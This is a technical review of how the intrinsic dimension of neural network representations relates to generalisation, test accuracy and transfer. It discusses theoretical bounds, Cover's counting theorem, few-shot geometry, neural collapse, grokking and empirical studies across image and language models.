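Dividing a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 into N equal smaller cubes gives each smaller cube sides of length N^(−1/d). This is roughly the distance from a new point to the nearest of N evenly scattered training points. The table shows this distance for N = 1,000,000.

| Dimension | Typical gap | Training points needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.001 | 4 million |
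| 10 | 0.25 | 1 billion |
| 20 | 0.50 | 1 trillion |

Let f be the network and F the correct labelling, and suppose that neither changes faster than its Lipschitz constant, K_f or K_F. If the network is exactly right at the training point x̂ nearest to a new point x, then

|f(x) − F(x)| ≤ |f(x) − f(x̂)| + |F(x̂) − F(x)| ≤ (K_f + K_F)·‖x − x̂‖

The error is therefore at most of order K·N^(−1/d), where K is the larger of the two constants. In *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, Konz and Mazurowski (2024) use this result to relate test loss to the dimension of the training images. They credit the result to earlier work by Bahri and colleagues.

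The constant K can matter more than the dimension. Konz and Mazurowski estimate K_F by comparing pairs of images with different labels and dividing 1 by the smallest distance between them. This "label sharpness" was about 2.5 times as high for medical scans as for natural images, which raises the bound by about 150%. Their main experiments used at most 1,750 training images. At N = 1,750, N^(−1/d) is 0.47 for d = 10 and 0.69 for d = 20, and it approaches 1 as d grows. Doubling the dimension from 10 therefore raises the bound by 45%, and no increase from 10 could raise it by more than 111%. Networks trained on medical scans did tend to have a higher test loss than networks trained on the same number of natural images of similar dimension, but Konz and Mazurowski caution that other differences between the datasets could explain this.

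The bound can also be far too pessimistic. Doimo notes that classical bounds based on model complexity give sufficient conditions for generalisation, and so does this one. If each class forms a tight cluster far from the others, the training point nearest to a test point always has the right label, even if the clusters have 100 dimensions.

### From images to the last hidden layer

Konz and Mazurowski extend the argument to the last hidden layer and conclude that the test loss is at most of order N^(−1/d), where d is now the dimension of the representations. They split the network into an encoder g, which produces the representation, and an output step h, and they split the correct labelling into matching parts G and H. They assume that g agrees with G, and h with H, on all the training images.

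The difficulty is in the step to new images. Let x be a new image and x̂ the training image with the nearest representation. Then

|h(g(x)) − H(G(x))| ≤ |h(g(x)) − h(g(x̂))| + |H(G(x̂)) − H(G(x))|

The first term on the right is small because the two representations are close. The second is the difference between the correct labels of the two images, and the assumptions do not make it small, because the network may have placed a new image of a cat next to a training image of a dog. Konz and Mazurowski derive their inequality for training images, where the loss is zero by assumption, and then apply it to test images. Choosing x̂ as the nearest training image in pixel space would make both terms small, but the bound would again depend on the dimension of the images.

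The argument that low dimension helps generalisation assumes that new images with nearby representations have the same label. This assumption can fail because training fits the encoder to the training labels. For example, a network that memorises random labels can map all the training images of each class to one point. The training representations then have a true dimension of zero and the network fits the training labels perfectly, but its accuracy on new images is at chance level. Measuring the dimension on new images would avoid part of this problem, but a network can still place new images in the wrong cluster.

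The proof also sets the Lipschitz constant of the output step to 1. This is correct for the softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, but not for the classifier weights that multiply the last hidden layer before the softmax is applied. Larger weights make the output more sensitive to small differences between representations without changing the dimension of the representations.

Despite these gaps, *IDEST* (Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot, 2026) cites the result as its reason for judging image encoders by dimension alone, without labels. Its estimator measures how fast the distances between neighbouring points shrink as more points are added. It connects n points by the shortest tree, whose roughly n edges each have a length of order n^(−1/d) in d dimensions, so the total length grows as n^(1−1/d). Ten times as many points make the tree 7.9 times as long in ten dimensions and 8.9 times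 as long in twenty. A small error in the growth rate therefore changes the estimate a great deal when the dimension is high.

### A map with dimension zero

If an encoder sends every image to the same point, the representation has dimension zero and no gaps, but with ten equally common classes the network is right only 10% of the time. This is consistent with the covering argument, because such a network cannot fit the training labels. Low dimension is therefore evidence of accuracy only if the network also fits its training data.

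A milder version of the problem is harder to notice. If a network collapses ten classes to ten points in the usual symmetric arrangement, the points span nine directions. Merging two of the classes reduces this to eight, and the network must then guess between those two. Even if it classifies every other example correctly, its accuracy falls from 100% to 90%.

The constant map has a very small generalisation gap because it performs about equally poorly on training and new data. Low dimension could therefore still be a reason to expect a small gap.

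### Convergence of the embedded distribution

*Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence* (Yu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) explicitly accounts for lost label information. It uses the Wasserstein distance to compare the distribution of representations in a sample with the distribution over all possible inputs. This is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For a sample of n inputs, it shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d).

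If a function has Lipschitz constant Λ, its averages under two distributions differ by at most Λ times the Wasserstein distance between them. Yu and colleagues apply this to a version of the loss that replaces each label Y with F*(Z), the best possible prediction from the representation Z. For a network that is already trained, and leaving out terms that shrink as 1/√n, they obtain

gap ≤ Λ·C·n^(−1/(d+ε)) + 2M·E‖Y − F*(Z)‖

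Here C and M are constants, ε is an arbitrarily small positive number, and Λ combines the Lipschitz constant of the later layers with that of F*. The last term is the error introduced by replacing the labels. For the constant map with ten classes, the best prediction gives each class a probability of 0.1. The average difference from the true label is then 0.9 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.8, close to its maximum of 2. In the first term, d is at least 2 by definition, so reducing the dimension below 2 does not improve the rate.

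No layers follow the network's output, so the bound there doesn't include the Lipschitz constant of later layers. Yu and colleagues conclude that the gap depends mainly on the dimension at the output, and they offer this as the reason why that dimension correlates with generalisation. But the bound still includes the smoothness of F*, the size of the cloud and the amount of label information lost, all of which can differ between networks.

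The theorem also requires a sample that the network did not train on. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and compute dimension and Wasserstein distance on held-out data, but some of their experiments use the training loss as the sample loss. For a fixed network and a held-out sample, Hoeffding's inequality is simpler and gives a tighter bound that does not depend on dimension. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, the average loss over 10,000 held-out examples is within 0.014 of the true average with 95% probability. For the same sample size in ten dimensions, n^(−1/d) is 0.40.

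The Wasserstein bound is more useful when the later layers are not fixed in advance, because it holds simultaneously for every choice of later layers with the same Lipschitz constant. It therefore suits training an output layer on new data while the encoder stays frozen. It does not justify using the encoder's own training data.

### Low rank and the complexity of a network

Other bounds account for training by restricting the set of functions a network could have learned. In *On Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Low Rank Layers*, Pinto, Rangamani and Poggio (2024) use Gaussian complexity, which measures how closely the outputs of a class of networks can match random noise on the training examples. A class that can match noise closely can also overfit.

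For linear networks with inputs of length at most R and an output of width h, they prove that

complexity ≤ R·√(h·r/m)·‖W₁‖·‖W₂‖⋯‖W_L‖

where ‖W‖ is the largest singular value of a weight matrix and r is the smallest rank of any matrix in the network. The rank enters because the sum of a matrix's squared singular values is at most r times the largest of them. Reducing the smallest rank from 100 to 4 therefore makes the bound five times smaller.

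For networks with ReLUs, the bound is of order

‖W₁‖⋯‖W_L‖·C^L·L·r·√(h/m)

where r limits the rank of all L layers and C is a constant. The ranks of different layers do not multiply, which is the main improvement over a layer-by-layer argument. But for ten layers of rank 10 and width 512, trained on 50,000 examples, the bound is about 10 even if C and all the norms equal 1. When the loss cannot exceed 1, this guarantees nothing.

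Rank here refers to the weights. Low-rank weights limit the true dimension of a layer's output, but the output can be low-dimensional without them. In their result on neural collapse, Zangrando and colleagues link low-rank weights to low-dimensional representations under weight decay, though only approximately when collapse is partial.

Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, use the representations themselves. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, and after some simplifications, they bound the gap between test and training loss by

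√[ (1/n)·Σ (width in + width out)·d_eff ]

The sum runs over the layers, and d_eff is a smoothed rank that counts the directions with substantial activity in the representations entering each layer. For five layers of width 512 and n = 50,000, the expression is 7.2 if the representations use all 512 directions, 1.0 if they use ten, and 0.3 if they use one.

This bound comes closest to justifying a link between representation dimension and the generalisation gap. It holds for all possible weights at once, so it covers networks fitted to the training labels. But the version that Li and Xu prove without extra conditions also depends on the representations of the whole population of inputs. It can be computed from training data alone only if those data have the same important directions as the population, and Li and Xu leave open when this is true. The bound also adds up contributions from all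 the layers, so a low dimension in the last hidden layer does not make it small if earlier layers use many directions.

### High dimension and linear separation

The classic argument for high dimension is a counting theorem that usually bears Thomas Cover's name and the date 1965. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, had already presented it a year earlier and credited several previous proofs. Take N points in d dimensions, with no d of them linearly dependent, and give each point one of two labels. Of the 2^N possible labellings, the number that a plane through the origin can separate is

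S(N, d) = 2·Σ (N − 1 choose k), with k running from 0 to d − 1

The proof adds one point at a time. Every separable labelling of the old points extends to the new point in at least one way. Both labels are possible exactly when a separating plane can pass through the new point, because a slight tilt then puts the point on either side. Requiring the plane to pass through that point uses up one dimension, so

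S(N + 1, d) = S(N, d) + S(N, d − 1)

Adding a constant third coordinate to four points in a plane allows for lines that do not pass through the origin, so d = 3. The formula then gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 separable labellings out of 16. If the points are the corners of a square, then in the two exceptions opposite corners share a label and adjacent corners differ. With the corners at (±1, ±1), the product of the two coordinates is 1 on one diagonal and −1 on the other. Adding this product as a coordinate therefore makes these two labellings separable as well.

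The new coordinate depends entirely on the old ones, so it adds a linear direction without raising the true dimension. A nonlinear layer can do the same. Cover's dimension is the number of linear directions, while the covering argument uses the true dimension, so the same representation can be good by both arguments. The closed curve with 50 frequencies has a true dimension of 1 but spreads equally in 100 directions. It is about 1,300 units long, so a million evenly spaced points along it are only 0.0013 units apart.

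A plane that separates the training points can still misclassify new ones, and Cover also examined this. Cover calls a new point ambiguous if planes that fit all the training labels can classify it differently. The table gives both results for 40 training points and planes that need not pass through the origin. In the last column, every separable labelling is equally likely.

| Dimension | Labellings that a plane can separate | Chance that a new point is ambiguous |
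|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0001% | 14% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 32% |
| 20 | 63% | 80% |

More dimensions make the labels easier to fit, but the fit then determines less about new points. But real classes are not random labellings. Cover points out that the analysis ignores how members of a class tend to cluster and how training methods tend to place the plane midway between the classes. Either tendency can make high dimension much less harmful than the last column suggests.

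### Learning a new class from a few examples

High dimension within each class has different effects depending on the task. Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, contrast two theories. The first extends Cover's question from single points to whole classes, and asks how many classes a plane can separate when it must put every member of a class on the same side. If each class's cloud has dimension D, well above 1, and radius R relative to the distance between classes, the number of separable classes per unit in the layer is about

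(1 + 1/R²) / D

With R = 1 and 1,000 units, the capacity is 200 classes for D = 10 and 100 for D = 20, so lower dimension within classes gives higher capacity. Li and colleagues note that capacity does not directly measure accuracy on new images.

The second theory favours high dimension. Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, study a classifier that learns two new classes, a and b, from m examples of each. It averages the examples of each class into a prototype and assigns a new image to the nearer one. If each class's cloud is roughly an ellipsoid, the error on class a is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds

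SNR = ½·[s + (R_b²/R_a² − 1)/m] / √[1/(D·m) + v_b/m + v_a]

Here R_a² and R_b² are the total variances of the two classes, and s is the squared distance between their centres divided by R_a². D is the participation ratio of class a. The terms v_a and v_b measure how much each class varies along the line between the centres.

The term 1/(D·m) comes from errors in the prototypes. With few examples, a prototype deviates from its class centre in a random direction. This error matters only if the new image deviates from the centre along the same direction. In high dimensions, two random deviations are nearly perpendicular, so the error has little effect. If the classes have equal variance and v_a and v_b are zero, only the product D·m matters, so quadrupling the dimension helps as much as quadrupling the number of examples.

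This benefit depends on the layer spreading the same total variance over more directions, rather than adding variance. If s is 0.5, D is 10 and there is one example per class, the error is 21%. Spreading the same total variance over 40 directions lowers the error to 6%. But if the 30 extra directions each add as much variance as each of the original ten, the total variance quadruples and s falls to 0.125, so the error rises to 35%.

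The other terms can also outweigh the dimension. The variation along the line between the centres, v_a, does not shrink with more examples, because a classifier that uses only the class averages cannot correct for it. Li and colleagues found that few-shot accuracy in a trained ResNet-50 kept improving towards the output even though the dimension within classes fell in the later layers. *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* (St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris, 2024) reports that differences in few-shot accuracy between network layers mostly followed dimension, while differences between brain areas mostly followed the distance between class centres.

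### What dimension alone would need

For a lower dimension to predict a lower error on the original task, the networks being compared would have to be alike in several other ways:

- They have equally many training examples and fit them equally well.
- Their outputs change equally fast across the cloud of representations, relative to its size.
- New inputs whose representations are close to those of training examples are equally likely to share their labels.
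- The dimension estimate reflects how quickly the gaps shrink at the distances in the sample, for new inputs as well as training ones.

A higher dimension predicts better few-shot learning only if the total variance within classes, the distance between class centres and the variation along the line between those centres stay the same.

These conditions are hard to meet even in a controlled experiment. Yu and colleagues trained six-layer networks on small images and narrowed the third layer from 100 units to 10. The estimated dimension fell, but the product of the weight matrices' largest singular values rose, especially at small widths. This product is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. The generalisation gap did not shrink consistently.

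## Last-layer dimension and test accuracy on the same task

Studies of image classifiers disagree about whether more accurate networks have a lower or higher dimension in the last hidden layer. Two studies that estimate dimension from nearest neighbours find it is lower, while a study of 52 networks that uses the participation ratio finds it is higher. All three could be right, because the two measures change differently when a network pulls its representations of each class together. Experiments that change one network at a time give little reason to think that lowering the dimension would by itself improve accuracy.

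### Lower neighbour-based estimates in better networks

Ansuini and colleagues compared the last hidden layers of the 14 ImageNet networks whose dimension profiles they had measured. They used TwoNN to estimate the dimension of each layer's representations on five random samples of 2,000 training images from all the categories. The estimates ranged from about 12 for ResNet-152 to about 25 for AlexNet. They compared these estimates with each network's top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct category is not among the network's five highest-scoring ones. The correlation between dimension and error was 0.94 across all 14 networks and 0.99 among the five ResNets. They proposed that the last-layer dimension of training-image representations could be used as a proxy for test accuracy when no held-out images are available.

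These 14 networks provide much less evidence than 14 unrelated ones would. Eight are versions of VGG, five are ResNets, and the other is AlexNet, which has both the highest error and the highest dimension. Deeper ResNets have lower error, so anything else that changes steadily with depth would also correlate strongly with error. The last hidden layer also has 512 units in the two least accurate ResNets and 2,048 in the other three, which could affect the dimension estimates.

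Ansuini and colleagues removed these differences in one test by training the same VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 from 50 different sets of random initial weights. The correlation between dimension and accuracy was −0.003. They point out that accuracy hardly varied between the runs, so there was little variation to predict. The test therefore doesn't refute the original result, but the evidence for that result still comes from comparisons between architectures.

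Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, found a relationship in the same direction in newer networks. Most were versions of ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows design choices from transformers. They ran the MLE with 100 neighbours on the networks' representations of photographs from a brain-imaging study. Networks with lower estimated dimension had higher accuracy on ImageNet. The relationship was weaker but still significant when they pooled 51 models from four architectures.

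Model size could explain much of this. In Yu and colleagues' data, the logarithm of the number of parameters has a correlation of −0.76 with dimension and 0.95 with ImageNet accuracy. If size were the only link between dimension and accuracy, their correlation would still be about −0.72 (−0.76 × 0.95). Models trained on larger datasets also tended to have lower dimension and higher accuracy. A more informative comparison would hold size and training data constant. Konz and Mazurowski tested a related law across 11 image datasets, but in their comparison the difficulty of the task changes along with the dimension.

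### A higher participation ratio in better networks

Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, found a correlation of the opposite sign using the participation ratio. In 52 ImageNet networks from 13 architecture families, with accuracies from 58% to 86%, the participation ratio of the last hidden layer on ImageNet images had a correlation of 0.50 with accuracy. Yadav then subtracted from both quantities what a linear fit on the logarithm of the parameter count predicted. The correlation between the remainders, called a partial correlation, was 0.67.

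With CIFAR-10 images, the partial correlation was 0.75. But the paper doesn't describe training these networks to classify CIFAR-10 images, so this figure may relate dimension on one set of images to accuracy on another. The ImageNet figure is safer for a comparison on the same task.

Shared architectures make this figure less certain too. The 95% confidence interval for a partial correlation of 0.67 would be 0.48 to 0.80 if all 52 networks were independent, but 0.15 to 0.90 if each of the 13 families counted as one observation. Parameter count is also a poor control for what makes one network better than another. The VGGs have about 140 million parameters and accuracies of 69–74%, while the more recent EfficientNets reach 78–84% with 5 to 66 million. Newer families differ from older ones in design and training methods, and either difference could raise both the participation ratio and the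 accuracy.

### How class separation could produce both signs

The choice of measure may explain why the signs differ. This is an inference, because none of the three studies reports both measures on the same activations.

When a network separates K equally common classes perfectly, the participation ratio of the pooled images is K − 1. To see what happens on the way there, suppose that a share b of the total variance lies between the class means, equally in K − 1 directions. Suppose the rest lies within the classes, equally in D other directions. The participation ratio is then

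PR = 1 / [b²/(K − 1) + (1 − b)²/D]

The table gives its value for D = 20 as the classes become more distinct.

| Classes | b = 20% | b = 50% | b = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 31 | 78 | 379 |
| 10 | 27 | 25 | 14 |
| 2 | 14 | 3.8 | 1.6 |

Clearer class separation raises the participation ratio when there are 1,000 classes and lowers it when there are two. So if better networks separate the classes more clearly, their participation ratio should be higher on ImageNet and lower on tasks with very few classes.

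Yadav's other experiments fit this prediction. SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, has two classes, so the participation ratio should approach 1. Across eight language models fine-tuned on it, the ratio fell from 4.4 for the least accurate model to 1.3 for the most accurate. MNLI, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, has three classes and a limit of 2. Across four models, the ratio fell from 5.2 to 1.9 as accuracy rose. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and a limit of 9. Across 11 networks trained on it, the ratio rose towards that limit, from 1.9 at 84% accuracy to 4.2 at 95%.

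| Study | Measure | Networks | Data measured | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ansuini and colleagues | TwoNN | 14 ImageNet classifiers | 2,000 ImageNet training images | 0.94 with error |
| Yu and colleagues | MLE | Mostly ConvNeXt | Photographs from a brain-imaging study | Negative with accuracy |
| Yadav | Participation ratio | 52 ImageNet classifiers | 2,000 ImageNet validation images | 0.50 with accuracy (partial 0.67) |
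| Yadav | Participation ratio | 11 CIFAR-10 classifiers | CIFAR-10 images | 0.98 with accuracy |
| Yadav | Participation ratio | 8 language models | SST-2 sentences | −0.96 with accuracy |
| Yadav | Participation ratio | 4 language models | MNLI sentence pairs | −0.94 with accuracy |

The MNLI correlation just misses significance at the 5% level because it has only four points. Yadav interprets the positive correlation on ImageNet as a benefit of richer representations. Class separation predicts the signs of all four correlations, including the negative ones on text, which Yadav's interpretation does not predict.

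Neighbour-based estimates do not approach K − 1, and they can even fall as the classes separate if many images have only one other image from their class in the sample. Ansuini and colleagues used 1,800 images for each estimate. In a random subset of that size from 1,000 equally common categories, about 30% of the images have only one other image from their class.

The effect can be large. Suppose TwoNN would give 50 both within and between categories. If the single neighbour from the same category is 10% closer than the nearest image from another category, the estimate for the pooled sample falls to about 22, and if it is 20% closer, to about 12. These values are close to the two ends of the range that Ansuini and colleagues found. But they report that the estimate for VGG-16 stayed stable when they varied the number of images. If this effect were the main cause, the estimate should have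 risen with larger samples, so the scatter within categories probably differs between networks as well.

Yu and colleagues provide some further support for the idea that the relationship between dimension and accuracy depends on how dimension is measured. The negative correlation was strongest when dimension was estimated in small neighbourhoods, weakened as the neighbourhoods grew, and in some cases became positive. A larger neighbourhood includes more images of other kinds, so the estimate depends more on how groups of images lie relative to each other, as the participation ratio does. A direct test would compute TwoNN and the participation ratio on the same images in the same networks, and repeat the comparison with different numbers of classes.

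### Language models answering multiple-choice questions

The correlation is less consistent in language models not trained on the specific task. In *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025) gave 28 models multiple-choice questions from several datasets. They applied Gride to the output of the last layer's feed-forward step at the final token, where the model produces its answer.

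Across six Llama models, lower dimension went with higher accuracy on all nine datasets with reported correlations, but the correlations ranged from −0.02 to −0.72. With only six models, a correlation has to be beyond ±0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, and none was. The strongest one, on SST-2, shrinks from −0.72 to −0.46 without Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had the highest accuracy (80%) and the lowest dimension (9.7).

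Joshi and colleagues then included every model that did better than guessing, whatever its family, and concluded that the correlation disappeared. But in their results it is weak on some datasets and strong on others. For four groups of exam questions, the correlations lie between −0.09 and 0.25. On two sentiment datasets and one about everyday causes and effects, they lie between −0.66 and −0.81. Another dataset about causes and effects gives −0.02, although it has two options per question, like those three. Neither the number of options nor the type of question therefore explains why the correlation varies between datasets.

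They also changed the prompt while keeping the model fixed. Adding solved examples lowered the last layer's estimated dimension. On arithmetic problems, adding up to 50 examples also tended to raise accuracy in the larger Pythia models. This comparison avoids differences between models, but the examples change the input as well as the accuracy.

Yadav also measured 15 next-token language models on news articles and reports a correlation of 0.69 between the last layer's participation ratio and the logarithm of that ratio divided by the first layer's. The last layer's ratio appears in both variables, and neither variable measures accuracy.

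### Memorised and incorrect labels

If low dimension is a sign of generalisation, a network that has only memorised its training data should have high-dimensional representations. Ansuini and colleagues tested this by shuffling the labels of MNIST and training a small convolutional network until it fitted every label. With the correct labels, the estimated dimension had fallen as the layers approached the output. With shuffled labels, it rose in the second half of the network and nearly reached ten, the width of the output layer. They concluded that a rise in dimension across the final layers could reveal inconsistent training labels without a test set.

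However, in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021), Zhu, Ding and colleagues report that sufficiently large networks show neural collapse even when the labels are random. A network that has fully collapsed on ten random classes has a participation ratio of 9 on its training images, the same as one that has learned ten real classes, so the measure cannot distinguish memorisation from learning on those images.

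The two findings may be compatible because they can concern different images. Ansuini and colleagues used test images for the network with correct labels, and presumably for the one with shuffled labels too. Fitting random labels does not train a network to place new images near any particular class, so test images can scatter widely even if the training images have collapsed to ten points. The measure also matters, because TwoNN is insensitive to how small the scatter within a class has become. The small MNIST network may also have fitted its labels without this collapse.

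Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, likewise treat collapse on the training set as a property of optimisation and collapse on new data as a property of generalisation. In their experiments, the training images often collapsed but the test images did not. If every test image sat at the mean of its own class, the network would make no test errors. But test images could also gather at ten points with some images at the wrong point. The pooled participation ratio would then be close to 9 whatever the accuracy, as long as each point had the same number of images.

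In *Dimensionality-Driven Learning with Noisy Labels* (2018), Ma, Wang and colleagues studied training with only some labels wrong. They tracked a neighbour-based estimate of dimension during training. With correct labels the estimate fell, but with many wrong labels it fell at first and then rose as the network began to fit the wrong labels. Their training method detects this turning point and then relies less on the given labels and more on the network's own predictions.

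However, when Ansuini and colleagues trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 with correct labels, the estimated dimension of the last hidden layer dropped sharply and then slowly increased, without substantial overfitting. They conclude that whether the dimension is a reliable sign of overfitting may depend on the architecture and the data.

### Regularisation beyond the best point

In *Relating Regularization and Generalization through the Intrinsic Dimension of Activations*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2022) compared networks that shared an architecture and a training set. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 25 strengths of weight decay and, separately, 16 rates of dropout. Both are forms of regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. Every network still classified all its training images correctly. The researchers then ran TwoNN on the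 validation images, which the networks had not trained on.

Stronger regularisation lowered the estimated dimension of the last hidden layer. Accuracy on the validation images rose at first, then fell as regularisation increased further, while the dimension kept falling. Architecture, data and training accuracy were the same throughout, so they cannot explain the result. A lower dimension can therefore go with better or worse generalisation, depending on how strong the regularisation already is.

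Brown and colleagues propose that excessive regularisation damages the early layers. The highest dimension estimate in the network always came after the first ResNet block, and it dropped quickly soon after accuracy passed its best value. The ratio of this estimate to the last layer's correlated positively with accuracy. They interpret this as evidence that a network needs varied features early on and a simple representation at the end, but weight decay and dropout also change many other properties of a network.

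Yadav's 52 networks show a similar pattern with a different measure, the participation ratio. Accuracy was higher in networks where this ratio fell by a larger proportion from the first layer to the last (a partial correlation of −0.71 for the logarithm of last over first). More accurate networks also had a higher ratio in the last layer, so their first-layer ratio must have been higher by an even larger factor. Both studies suggest that the last layer's dimension is easier to interpret alongside that of earlier layers.

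### Sudden generalisation

Brown and colleagues also followed networks during grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but generalises only much later and quite suddenly. They trained 16 small transformers on division modulo 97, where a ÷ b is the number c for which b × c leaves remainder a when divided by 97. The runs differed in weight decay and in the number of possible problems used for training.

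In the networks that grokked, the estimated dimension of the last layer dropped suddenly as validation accuracy rose. Its lowest value averaged 8.5 in these runs and 16.2 in those that had not grokked after 40,000 steps. The dimension measured on the training examples fell in the same way, although training accuracy had long been 100%. This is better evidence for a link between dimension and generalisation than the comparisons across architectures, because it compares each network with itself at different stages of training and the drop can be detected from the training data alone.

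It does not establish that the drop in dimension caused the improvement. Learning the rule for division changes a network's whole representation, and that change may produce both the lower dimension and the higher accuracy. The difference between the two averages is also hard to interpret, because weight decay and the amount of training data affect whether a network groks in time. In some runs with little training data, the dimension rose sharply as grokking began, then fell below its earlier level, so for a short time a higher dimension went with better generalisation.

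### Adding noise and removing directions

Yadav tried to establish causation by changing the activations of trained networks. The first experiment added random noise to the last hidden layer of three networks trained on CIFAR-10. More noise raised the participation ratio and lowered accuracy, and the two changes had a correlation of −0.94 across all networks and noise levels. But when comparing different networks, Yadav found a positive correlation between participation ratio and accuracy.

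| Network | Accuracy before | Participation ratio before | Increase with the most noise | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 9.8 | 219 | 1.5 |
| ResNet-34 | 85.9% | 9.2 | 217 | 1.7 |
| DenseNet-121 | 88.4% | 10.0 | 666 | 75.7 |

In the ResNets, the dimension increased more than twentyfold while test accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. DenseNet-121 lost nearly all its accuracy, so it largely determines the pooled correlation. Yadav suggests that the noise spread through the network's dense connections, which pass each layer the outputs of all earlier layers in the same block. But only the final classifier comes after the last hidden layer, where the noise was added, so this explanation does not fit the experiment as described.

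The experiment does not separate the effect of dimension from the effect of noise. The classifier turns ResNet-18's 512 activations into ten scores, so activity along at least 502 perpendicular directions has no effect on any score. Noise confined to these directions would raise the participation ratio by about as much as noise in all directions, without changing any prediction. Accuracy falls because the noise also enters the directions that the classifier uses.

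Yadav repeated the test on ResNet-18 with four kinds of noise and found a strong negative correlation between dimension and accuracy for each. This is expected whenever stronger noise increases both dimension and error. Comparing different kinds of noise is more informative, because the same change in dimension can accompany quite different losses of accuracy. Uniform noise and randomly zeroed activations can both raise the participation ratio by about 42, but uniform noise lowers accuracy by 0.43 percentage points and zeroed activations lower it by 0.86.

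In the second experiment, Yadav lowered the dimension by keeping only the principal components with the most variance. Keeping nine of the 512 components left ResNet-18's accuracy within 0.15 percentage points of its original value, but keeping eight lowered it by about three points. The other two networks also needed nine. Ten separate class means span nine directions, so this result agrees with the account of class separation.

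Lowering the participation ratio from 9.8 to 8.1 left accuracy almost unchanged, and lowering it further reduced it. This shows that the discarded directions were unnecessary for these predictions, but not that a network benefits from losing them. Yadav nevertheless describes the reduction as an improvement in geometry and treats the two experiments together as proof of causation in both directions.

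### Regression needs enough dimensions

The effect of compression can be clearer in regression, where a network predicts continuous numbers instead of classes. Dong, Adhikari and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension*, trained networks on several regression tasks. In five of them, the network had to copy an expert controller by predicting the forces at a simulated robot's joints.

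In regression, a network that predicts n numbers has collapsed when its last hidden layer's vectors lie almost entirely in the n directions with the most variance. Slightly stronger weight decay was often enough to cause this. On the robot tasks, collapsed networks had higher test errors than uncollapsed ones. With two numbers to predict, some networks compressed their representations further, onto a curve within the two-dimensional plane, which principal components alone did not show.

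Dong and colleagues therefore used TwoNN to compare the dimension of the last hidden layer with that of the correct outputs, or targets. The estimates for the robot targets ranged from 2.0 for two joint forces to 7.4 for eight, which is low enough for TwoNN to be fairly accurate. The number of outputs can be a misleading guide to the target dimension, since one artificial task with 25 outputs had an estimated target dimension of only 8.0.

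Collapsed networks typically had a lower dimension than their targets. Among networks below the targets' dimension, those with a higher dimension had lower test errors. Above it, the best dimension depended on the data, and networks with a lower dimension tended to do better when there were few examples or the targets were noisy. Dong and colleagues suggest choosing between trained networks by how close their last-layer dimension is to that of the targets, which could reduce the number of costly trials on a robot.

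The threshold arises because the step from the last hidden layer to the output is linear, so it cannot raise the true dimension. Suppose two joint forces vary independently and evenly between 0 and 1, so the targets fill a square. If the hidden vectors lie on a curve, the predictions do too. For example, a network that predicts the first force exactly but always predicts 0.5 for the second has a mean squared error of 1/12 on the second, however much training data it has. A winding curve could pass closer to every point of the square, but the network would then have to respond very sharply to small changes in its input.

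The experiments do not fully isolate this effect, because strong weight decay can also worsen a network's fit to its targets in other ways. The explanation still accounts for a difference between regression and classification. A classifier's targets are K separate points with a true dimension of zero, so even a representation that places each class at a single point can produce every label correctly.

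## Compressed representations and performance on new tasks

A network can distinguish its training categories by mapping each one to a single point, but those points may be of little use for a different task. In image classifiers trained on small images with few categories, the late, compressed layers often transfer worse than earlier ones. This loss is weak or absent in most of the large networks that people reuse. In networks trained without labels, better transfer tends to go with a higher effective rank and a lower estimated intrinsic dimension. Both can hold because the two quantities describe different properties of the representations.

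### What a new classifier can recover

A network trained to tell cats from dogs doesn't need to retain information about the background, but a new task, such as telling whether the animal is indoors, may depend on it. If the network maps all cats to one point and all dogs to another, a new classifier using those representations must give the same answer for every cat. With K points and a larger number C of equally common new categories, no classifier can exceed an accuracy of K/C, which is 10% for ten points and 100 categories. Real images from new categories don't fall exactly on the old points, so their representations usually preserve some of the differences between them.

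A layer can also shrink the variation along a direction without removing it. A linear probe could in principle use large weights to compensate, but weight decay penalises them, and training may stop before the probe reaches them. The probe's accuracy can therefore fall even though the layer still holds the information. Accuracy can also rise with depth, even though no layer adds information about the input, because a nonlinear layer can let a linear probe read a distinction that it couldn't read from earlier layers. The best layer for a new task is deep enough that a linear probe can read the distinctions the task needs, but not so deep that the network has shrunk or removed them.

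### The tunnel effect

In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) located this turning point by fitting a linear probe to every layer of fully connected networks, VGGs and ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or CINIC-10, a larger dataset with ten categories. The "tunnel" begins at the first layer whose probe reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy, and the layers before it form the "extractor". The table also shows where the tunnel begins with a threshold of 98%.

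| Network | Training images | Tunnel starts (95%) | Tunnel starts (98%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 13 layers | CIFAR-10 | layer 4 | layer 5 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | layer 7 | layer 7 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 | layer 8 | layer 8 |
| VGG-19 | CINIC-10 | layer 7 | layer 7 |
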